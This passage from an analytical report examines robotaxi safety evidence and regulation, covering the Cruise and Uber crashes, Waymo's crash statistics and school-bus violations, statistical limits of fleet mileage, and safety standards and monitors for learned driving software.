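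An exemption requires review before launch. The law lets the public comment on a company's petition, and it limits this type of exemption to two years and 2,500 vehicles a year. By contrast, Tesla's deadline for answering NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab came eight weeks after the first rides. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the agency had made clear through Zoox's case that it expected driverless car developers to seek exemptions. She said the Cybercab inquiry probably shows that NHTSA is "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

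NHTSA is examining whether the Cybercab's equipment meets federal standards, not how well its software drives. The agency could conclude that the car complies with every standard without learning whether it would stay still with a person underneath it. No federal standard covers that, and NHTSA does not need to examine it to decide whether a brake pedal is necessary.

### Laws that require evidence before launch

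Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to get government authorisation before it can market or use a car as self-driving. The act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Giving false safety information or withholding important information is a crime, with a longer maximum sentence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under such a law, Cruise could have faced charges for staying silent about the dragging, even without a false written report. The act also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents independently of the company. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

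The United Nations regulation on automated driving, which negotiators scheduled for adoption in June 2026, combines several of the checks above. An approval authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management system, assess its safety case and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to report on safety after launch. The regulation would not bind American regulators.

In April 2025, California's DMV proposed requiring safety cases and, as San Francisco had wanted in 2023, reports on cars that get stuck in the road. From July 2026, a separate state law allows police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices give the DMV information that companies do not control, although officers can report only the mistakes they see.

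The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to have a safety case, but it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if Congress passes such a requirement, regulators will be no better able to verify developers' claims unless they have the staff and legal power to test them.

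## Can a fleet be safer than human drivers and still behave unacceptably?

A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still repeatedly do something no careful driver would do. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in the first months of the 2025 school year they drove past stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times. Cruise defended itself with its average record, but in 2023 it had driven too few miles to know how often its cars would seriously hurt someone.

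### Cruise's appeal to its record

In April 2023, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. After the October crash, Cruise's leaders kept the fleet running and, as Koopman recounts, justified this by citing "overall driving and safety records".

A good safety record is relevant when deciding whether to ground a fleet, because grounding cars that prevent crashes does harm. But after the crash, Cruise's leaders needed to know how soon the same software fault might hurt someone else, and they could not learn that from an overall collision rate.

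If the fleet drove half a million miles in the three weeks before California suspended its permits, the chance of a repeat was between 0.5% and 5%, based on Cruise's later estimate of one such collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is fairly low, but Cruise had not made the estimate when it decided to keep the fleet running. It could also have removed most of the risk without stopping, by putting operators back in the cars.

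### What a fair comparison needs

US companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, identified 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. It could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it had mileage only for Waymo (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

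A fleet should be compared with human drivers on similar roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet in San Francisco could therefore have half the injury crash rate of local drivers and still have a higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix.

Crash rates for a fleet and for human drivers also have to count the same thing. Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That works out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

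Reporting differs even more. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, while companies had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving driverless or supervised cars were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Comparing the full count with police records would make automated cars look more than four times worse than they should.

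Finally, the comparison has to separate crashes by severity, because an overall collision rate mostly measures minor crashes, which are far more common than crashes that cause serious injuries.

### What five million miles could show

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain type of event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n* per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. If events happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

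Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles by October 2023. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 60 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 in 2022 and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Cruise therefore could not have ruled out that its cars were 40 times as deadly as human drivers. Human drivers would have had a 94% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

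The table extends this to injuries, using Waymo's San Francisco benchmarks for the first two rows and the 2022 national rate for the third.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in five million miles | What Cruise's mileage could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 6.71 | 34 | A large difference from human drivers |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.39 | 2 | Only that the fleet was several times worse |
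| Death | 0.0134 | 0.07 | Almost nothing |

If the October crash was the fleet's only one with a serious injury, the 95% interval for the fleet's rate of such crashes ran from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million miles. Cruise's cars could have had far fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, or almost three times as many. The April comparison was even weaker evidence on serious injuries, because human drivers would be expected to have only 0.4 such crashes in a million miles. Cruise had enough data for a claim about minor collisions, and perhaps about injuries in general, but not about serious injuries, the type of harm its leaders were weighing in October.

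### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven much further. Its comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

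Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type. The intervals below are rough calculations from its counts and don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
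| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest in rear-end crashes, probably because other drivers cause many of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often. The advantage was also relatively small in secondary crashes, the category closest to Cruise's San Francisco crash.

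Waymo's own staff did much of this work, although they published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The method favours Waymo in one respect, because it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police and adds them to the human benchmark. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The correction matters more for Waymo's stronger claim, made in September 2026, that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Waymo based this on its cars having had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum. It would be about 510 without the correction, and it also depends on the assumption that average human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo's cars drove.

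IIHS did its own analysis and found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable.

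IIHS did its own analysis for this check, but it relied on crash reports that companies filed and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Its researchers also had to read and classify the reports by hand, which they say they cannot keep doing as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, so an error in Waymo's mileage is unlikely to explain those reductions.

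Some critics think average human drivers are too low a standard, because they include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many of their cars are old. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims by adding drivers of recent cars as a second benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

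The results also apply only where Waymo collected the data. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

It also makes no separate claim about deaths. At the 2022 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would be expected to result in about 3.6 deaths, too few to detect even a halving of the rate. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 7.2 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo drove just under four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so it would need more than 30 years to cover that distance at the same pace, though its fleet is growing.

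### Driving past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car went around a bus that was letting students off. NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers traced the incidents to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car would stop for a bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo had designed its cars to make way for such vehicles, and the feature had not caused this problem before the update.

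The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo corrected the software on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations and no collisions. It also records that, before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but it does not give the rates.

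The lack of collisions is only mildly reassuring. With 19 incidents in Austin and nobody hit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 16% on the chance of hitting someone per incident. The true risk is surely much lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians. But one car drove on while a student was crossing, and Waymo's crash statistics, however good, would not include that incident.

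Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. The district's police told FOX Business that Waymo refused, according to *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, which also reported 20 citations. NHTSA also asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

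The violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause from the August fault. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A claim that Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses therefore has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

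On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo replied it had received no citations involving school buses since March. That suggests improvement, but schools were closed for the summer for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to have recorded the violation.

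### The case for judging by averages

Those who judge robotaxis by their average safety argue that people hold the cars to a standard they have never applied to human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, said that people had expected automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*). He wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles instead of reacting to "a single viral video".

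The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January supports his point about human drivers. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally and only one was a Waymo, but nobody proposed taking the other five models of car off the road.

Waymo's figures also allow an estimate of the harm caused by delay. Its cars drive just under four million miles a week, and have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than average drivers would over the same distance, and about three fewer serious ones a month. Suspending the whole fleet over school buses would give up that benefit for as long as the suspension lasted, assuming people made the same trips in ordinary cars. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled introducing slightly safer cars early against waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the early start prevented more harm.

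This is a strong argument against grounding Waymo's fleet. It would have been a weak argument against grounding Cruise's in October 2023, because it depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and Cruise could not show that for serious injuries. It also leaves out partial restrictions. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles, so keeping cars off the road there for three hours on each school day would have affected only about 1% of the fleet's driving.

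### Why an average is not enough

A fleet can reduce total injuries while increasing the risk to some people. For example, human drivers in a city might injure 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, while robotaxis would injure 20 of each. Total injuries would fall by 60%, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the service, would be twice as likely to be hurt. Waymo's data, by contrast, show a larger reduction for pedestrians than for crashes overall. But pedestrians are a broad group, and a figure for all of them could easily miss a danger to children getting off school buses.

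An average over many software versions can also hide a bad one. Suppose Waymo had released a version with twice the serious crash rate of human drivers and used it for eight weeks at two million miles a week. It would have caused about seven serious crashes, but Waymo's overall serious crash rate would still be about 83% lower than that of human drivers.

Software faults also spread differently from human mistakes. One person passing a school bus is little evidence of what the next driver will do, but the August release put the same faulty prediction in more than 3,000 cars. A company can correct its cars just as quickly, which no one can do with human drivers, and Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days. But the company has to find the fault first, and in Austin the school district's cameras and police helped to find it.

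The law mostly judges what a driver did on a particular occasion. Someone with 20 years of safe driving still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and can be liable for hitting a child. Koopman applies the same reasoning to the Cruise car's acceleration towards the woman in the crosswalk, which he says "might be seen as negligent driving". A low collision rate across Cruise's fleet has no bearing on whether the car was driven carefully in that instance.

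A fleet's average safety should count when choosing a remedy, because society punishes individual drivers to make them and others more careful, whereas the aim with a fleet is arguably just to reduce harm. But a good average doesn't make the behaviour acceptable, especially when the company can correct it without giving up any of the benefit. Waymo seems to agree. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries but said that high standards also meant recognising when its cars should do better.

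Rare, severe harms are the hardest problem for anyone relying on averages. Cruise estimated that a crash like its own might happen as rarely as once in 100 million miles. To show that the rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such a crash, more miles than Waymo's latest comparison covers. Developers have to find such dangers through analysis and testing because they won't have enough crash data in time.

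### Requiring both

The obvious answer is to require both a good average safety record and the absence of unreasonable behaviour. Waymo already separates the two in principle. It uses crash statistics to check cars already in use, and says that whether a new version is "safe enough" depends on its safety case, which must show an absence of unreasonable risk before release. The weakness is that Waymo itself decides what is unreasonable.

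Requiring a car to pass both tests would also stop a company from picking whichever comparison suits it, as Koopman accused Cruise's engineering analysis of doing. If a car detected a danger in time to avoid it but reacted too late, the company could not excuse the car by arguing that a person would have reacted late too.

The main difficulty is defining unreasonable behaviour. A workable definition might cover things a careful and competent driver would almost never do and that put someone in serious danger, such as passing a stopped school bus or moving while a person might be under the car. It can't include every mistake, since no fleet would pass. Regulators would need to write down the most important examples in advance, because otherwise companies would learn the rules only after breaking them.

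They would also need to know how often each situation arises. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in Austin, so the 19 violations might represent a rate of one in a hundred encounters or one in ten thousand. Waymo could report that number from its logs, and cameras on the buses could provide a comparable number for human drivers.

A strict second test could lead to more deaths if failing it always meant suspending a fleet that is safer overall than human drivers. A regulator could instead restrict the cars only where the behaviour occurs, and suspend the fleet only for faults that could hurt someone almost anywhere. Cruise's fault was of that kind, because a car can hit a person on any street. Passing school buses happens at predictable times and places, so a restriction could address it.

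Waymo has since shown that narrow restrictions, like the one Austin's schools had requested for a few hours a day, are practical. In May 2026 it recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A later recall concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

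## What do the crashes show about arguments for learned driving software?

Both crashes involved errors that learned software commonly makes, but ordinary design choices turned those errors into harm. Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, and its design erased her earlier positions each time. Cruise's software lost track of the injured woman, and its design let the car move without finding her first. A safety argument for a car with learned software therefore has to cover what the whole car does when that software is wrong.

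### Learned errors and designed responses

The NTSB describes how Uber's software classified objects but does not identify which parts were learned. Developers usually use learned models for classification, so the unstable classification was probably an error in a learned component. Cruise's prediction model was certainly learned, but Cruise redacted most of Exponent's description of how the car recognised objects. Parts of this table are therefore inferences.

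| Stage | Learned part | Engineers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, before the emergency | Classification kept changing | Erase earlier positions at each change; treat "other" objects as stationary |
| Tempe, last 1.2 seconds | None | Wait one second, then slow gently |
| San Francisco, before the Nissan hit the woman | Predicted correctly that she would leave the lane in time | Speed up on the strength of that prediction; never check her path against the Nissan's |
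| San Francisco, before the Cruise car hit her | Recognised her only intermittently | Drop her from the car's model of the scene |
| San Francisco, after contact | Never recognised her legs | Pull over without locating her |

Uber's car could have stopped in time, even with exactly the same classifier mistakes, if its software had been designed to keep Herzberg's previous positions and predict her path from her movement alone. Lidar detected her from 5.2 seconds before impact. A person walking at 3 mph moves about 1.3 metres in a second, which lidar can easily measure, so the software would have had good evidence that she was crossing by 4.2 seconds before impact. To stop within its braking limits, it needed to detect the emergency no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact.

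Improving only the classifier would have been less reliable. Suppose it wrongly changes a person's classification in 2% of readings and takes ten readings a second. If the errors are independent, the chance of three seconds without a change is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 97%, but the software would still erase the positions of about three people in every hundred in that time. Real errors also tend to cluster on people who look unusual to the software, such as someone pushing a bicycle at night.

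Cruise's rule of treating unclassified objects as possible pedestrians protected against one error by the learned software, but the car had no similar protection against errors in locating the woman.

A car can also respond badly to a correct prediction, as Cruise's did when it sped up towards the woman. Koopman warns that it is risky to accelerate based on high confidence in what a pedestrian intends. A safety argument that dealt only with the learned part's mistakes would not have covered this failure.

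### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers malfunctions, so it is of little help with a crash like the one in San Francisco, where Exponent found no hardware or software failure. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. According to its introduction, this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

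The standard divides functional insufficiencies, the design limits behind such dangers, into two kinds. In an insufficiency of specification, engineers specify the wrong behaviour or leave out a situation, as Cruise did when it specified a pullover after a side impact with a person. In a performance insufficiency, the system does not do what they specified well enough, as when Cruise's software recognised the woman only intermittently. More training data might fix the recognition problem, but it would not change the pullover rule.

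A developer following ISO 21448 identifies hazards and sets criteria for how much risk may remain. It then looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose an insufficiency, and changes or restricts the system to address them. It tests known scenarios, estimates the risk from unknown ones, and keeps watching for problems after release.

In Tempe, Uber's operators already routinely encountered the triggering condition of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The San Francisco crash was harder to foresee, and Koopman reports that Cruise's staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" in discussing it afterwards. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. This is especially important for unknown scenarios, because a team will not look for a danger it has already dismissed as absurd.

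ISO published the first version of this guidance in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and the 2022 edition extended it to all levels of automation. By July 2026, ISO had a new edition at the working-draft stage.

### Why the usual evidence is weak

Engineers normally write a specification of what a program must do, then check the program against it. They can specify a braking limit of 7 m/s² exactly, but nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". It would have to include people pushing bicycles, people lying on a car's hood and people with only their legs visible. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, so any case missing from the examples is also missing from the specification.

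Test sets have the same gap. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 100,000 is of a type the software always gets wrong. A random test set of 50,000 encounters has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. Even if it contained five, the failures would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer has to collect or stage such cases deliberately, which depends on someone thinking of them. Koopman suspects that Cruise's training data had such a gap for legs under a car.

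Retraining further weakens the evidence from earlier versions of a model. Suppose a model fails 100 cases in a test set of 10,000, and a retrained version fails 80. The retrained version may have fixed 60 old failures and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the new failures involve people with bicycles, the update has made the car more dangerous for them, even though it fails fewer cases overall. A developer therefore needs to compare the two versions case by case, and to limit failures for important groups as well as in total.

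Retraining a neural network can change its response to almost any scene. Changes to hand-written software can also cause new failures, but engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. Waymo's school-bus violations show that an update to prediction software can disrupt behaviour that worked before, although it is unclear from the recall report whether the update involved retraining.

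### Assuring the learned component

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, produces the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test on a model.
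3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the finished model against the requirements.
6. Install the model in the vehicle and test them together.

Each stage produces a section of written argument, and a problem at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one.

One example in the guidance requires the car to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. In the second stage, this becomes a rule that the box the model draws around each pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Engineers can measure this, but they would need another rule for people the model misses completely, because those people have no box.

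The example is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the vehicle's requirements. A car with Uber's 2018 braking limits needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so detecting someone at 50 metres would leave it about 0.4 seconds to react, less than the 0.53 seconds Cruise's software took. A model could also fully meet the requirement and still fail to detect Herzberg, because she was not near a crossing.

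AMLAS takes the vehicle's requirements as given, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify them. It allows a developer to set less strict requirements for the learned component if another part of the system, which can be a person, provides a backup. But Hawkins and colleagues say the developer has to consider human factors such as automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Uber's reliance on a lone operator would have been hard to defend under that requirement.

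The car industry now has its own guidance, which covers more of the system's life cycle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Under it, a developer derives safety requirements for the AI, chooses an architecture, manages the data, tests the system and analyses how its errors could cause harm. After release, the developer collects data from the road and periodically reassesses the safety argument. If the developer retrains the AI, it must validate and approve the system again before putting it back on the road.

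ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles rather than detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. This is sensible, but each developer must then justify its own thresholds. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS covers vehicle-level hazard analysis. A developer could therefore follow both documents carefully for its pedestrian detector and still adopt Uber's braking delay or Cruise's pullover rule, which it could catch only through the safety case for the whole vehicle.

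### Monitors that do not need to name the object

A monitor is a separate, simpler program that slows or stops the car when the main software makes a mistake. It doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. One that used lidar could work as follows:

1. Remove the laser readings that come from the road surface.
2. Group the remaining readings into objects.
3. Measure how each object has moved over the past second.
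4. Estimate where it could be when the car arrives.
5. Ease off if that area includes the car's lane, and brake hard if waiting any longer would make a collision unavoidable.

A safety monitor needs to measure how objects are moving. One that reacted only to objects already in the lane would have detected Herzberg about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 0.92 g under the higher jerk limit Uber later adopted, the car would still have hit her at about 25 mph. A monitor that tracked her movement could have acted more than two seconds sooner.

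A monitor that predicts movement will give false alarms for people who walk towards the kerb and then stop, so it should first slow the car gently instead of waiting as Uber's software did.

The monitor also has to fail for different reasons from the main software. Suppose the main software misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one person in 100,000. But if a tenth of the main software's misses have a cause that makes the monitor miss the person too, such as a shared lidar blind spot, both will miss about one in 9,000. After the San Francisco collision, a second program using the same lidar would have had the same poor view of the woman, so data from the wheels or the side camera would have been more useful.

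### A worked example: "A struck person is never forgotten"

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in a safety case, with a threshold beyond which the developer treats the claim as false. UL 4600 includes such indicators. A fleet's overall crash rate is a poor indicator, because a rise in crashes does not show which claim is false.

The claim "A struck person is never forgotten" would have applied to both stages of the San Francisco crash. It needs a more precise wording before anyone can test it:

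*If the car's sensors show that any vehicle has hit a person nearby, the software treats that person as present until it locates them again or a human confirms where they are. Until then, the car does not drive into any area where they could be.*

The software could draw that area as a circle around the person's last known position and expand it at the speed of the vehicle that hit them. The Nissan was travelling at 21.7 mph (9.7 metres per second), so the circle would have grown by the width of a lane in less than 0.4 seconds. Cruise's software stopped tracking the woman 2 seconds before contact. Even if the circle had started growing only then, it would have reached the Cruise car's lane about 1.6 seconds before contact. The car needed only 0.78 seconds to stop short of her.

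| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software recognises that a vehicle has hit a person | Staged collisions with dummies, and recordings of real ones |
| It remembers the person when recognition fails | Recorded scenes in which engineers delete every detection of the person after the impact |
| It keeps the car out of the area where the person could be | Simulations and track tests, including starts from a standstill |
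| It does not mistake someone else for the person | Tests in which bystanders run to the scene |

Deleting the detections tests most directly what the car does when its learned part is wrong, and engineers do not have to guess why recognition might fail. The test with bystanders matters because people often rush to help after a crash, and the software could match one of them to its record of the injured person and register that the injured person had stood up.

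If the whole system passes 300 varied trials without a failure, its true failure rate in similar cases is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If a fleet encounters a struck person once every five million miles, the system would then lose track of that person less than about once every 500 million miles. This figure applies only if the trials resemble real collisions.

Real collisions are too rare to provide early warning, so the developer also needs an indicator based on more common events. The indicator could count cases in which the software stops tracking a pedestrian within 10 metres of the car although later sensor data show that the person was still there. A separate program, with people checking a sample, would have to find these cases in the recordings, because the driving software cannot report a pedestrian it is no longer tracking.

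Suppose the safety case allows one such loss per 100,000 close encounters, and the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day. The developer would expect three losses in three days and could set the threshold at eight. If losses occur independently, a fleet at the permitted rate would reach eight in about 1% of three-day periods. If an update made losses five times as common, the fleet would reach eight in about 98% of them. Three days of ordinary driving could therefore reveal a fault that might not injure anyone for millions of miles.

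Reaching the threshold should have consequences that the developer has decided in advance:

- The developer stops distributing the new software and returns the fleet to the previous version.
- Engineers mark the claim as unsupported, along with every other claim that depends on it.
- The update goes back on the road only after engineers have found the cause, repeated the tests and obtained a new approval.

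The threshold should be stricter, at zero, for cases in which a car moves towards a person who has been hit without having located them. One case should be enough to suspend driverless operation until the developer can ensure that its cars stay still after a collision. Under this rule, the San Francisco crash would have grounded Cruise's fleet that night, whatever the fleet's average safety record.

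The main weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses the thresholds. The common indicator may also predict the rare danger poorly. Software could get better at tracking people who walk behind parked cars but stay bad at tracking people thrown into the air. The staged tests therefore have to continue alongside the indicator.

### When there is no separate prediction to inspect

An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands, with no hand-written rules in between. Some of these models also output predictions that people can read, but the planned path doesn't have to depend on them.

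The main argument for end-to-end models is that they cope better with scenes unlike those in their training data. *Argus* (2025) attributes the heavy investment in them to this ability, and notes that they work without detailed maps or extensive hand-written rules. Both crashes give this argument some support. An end-to-end model would not have to assign a woman pushing a bicycle to one of four categories, or discard her earlier positions when the category changed. If it did not use a map, it would also have no mislabelled lane edge to act on.

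But without explicit rules, there are fewer places to look for mistakes. *Argus* describes end-to-end systems as lacking the explicit logic and safety boundaries of systems built from separate parts. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list each classification and predicted path because Uber's software produced them separately. Uber's engineers could then change the rule that erased earlier positions. With an end-to-end model, investigators might have only the sensor data and the path the model produced, and engineers would usually have to retrain the whole model to correct a mistake.

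Better generalisation has not eliminated severe failures either. According to *DriveSafer* (2026), end-to-end models have a significant number of catastrophic failures, which limits their practical use. Its method penalises unsafe behaviour during training and steers the model away from it during driving. On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, this cut the number of scenes with a score of zero by 48%. The average score was 90.3 out of 100, but a model could in principle reach that average while scoring zero in almost 10% of scenes. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the scenes that matter most. The method has also not yet been tried on a real car.

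*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing safety analysis methods struggle to identify all the risks of end-to-end driving models. It extends hazard analysis beyond the car's operation to data preparation, training, verification and deployment. This makes sense because an end-to-end model has no written list of goals from which "crossing mid-block" could be missing. The equivalent mistake would be to train the model on too few examples of people crossing mid-block.

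*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end vehicle. The method's safety cases include defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim that a car detects pedestrians might be that the training data contain nobody lying under a vehicle. Recording this doubt gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, but someone still has to think of the doubt first.

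Some newer models also accept instructions and explain their driving in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, in a simulator. They focus on a new hazard, a passenger who tells the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian. Their argument has one branch for rejecting unsafe instructions and another for accepting safe ones. The nine driving situations they list include turning, overtaking and reversing, but not what the car does after a collision, so the case would not have exposed Cruise's fault. A model's explanations are also weak evidence, because it can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on how it drove.

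*Argus* instead adds an outside monitor that detects hazards, takes over from the end-to-end model when necessary, and later hands control back. In tests with three models, it prevented about 64% of safety violations, a substantial improvement that still leaves more than a third. Engineers also again have to decide how certain a hazard must be before the monitor takes over and how hard it may then brake, which is the kind of choice that went wrong at Uber.

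Developers can still test whether an end-to-end model keeps the car stopped when a person the car has struck disappears from the sensor data. Engineers could edit a recorded collision to remove the person for a second, then check in simulation whether the car moves. This doesn't require inspecting the model's predictions. But the editing may leave traces that affect the model, and without a readable record of where the model places the person, engineers cannot tell whether the car stayed stopped because the model retained information about the person or for an unrelated reason.
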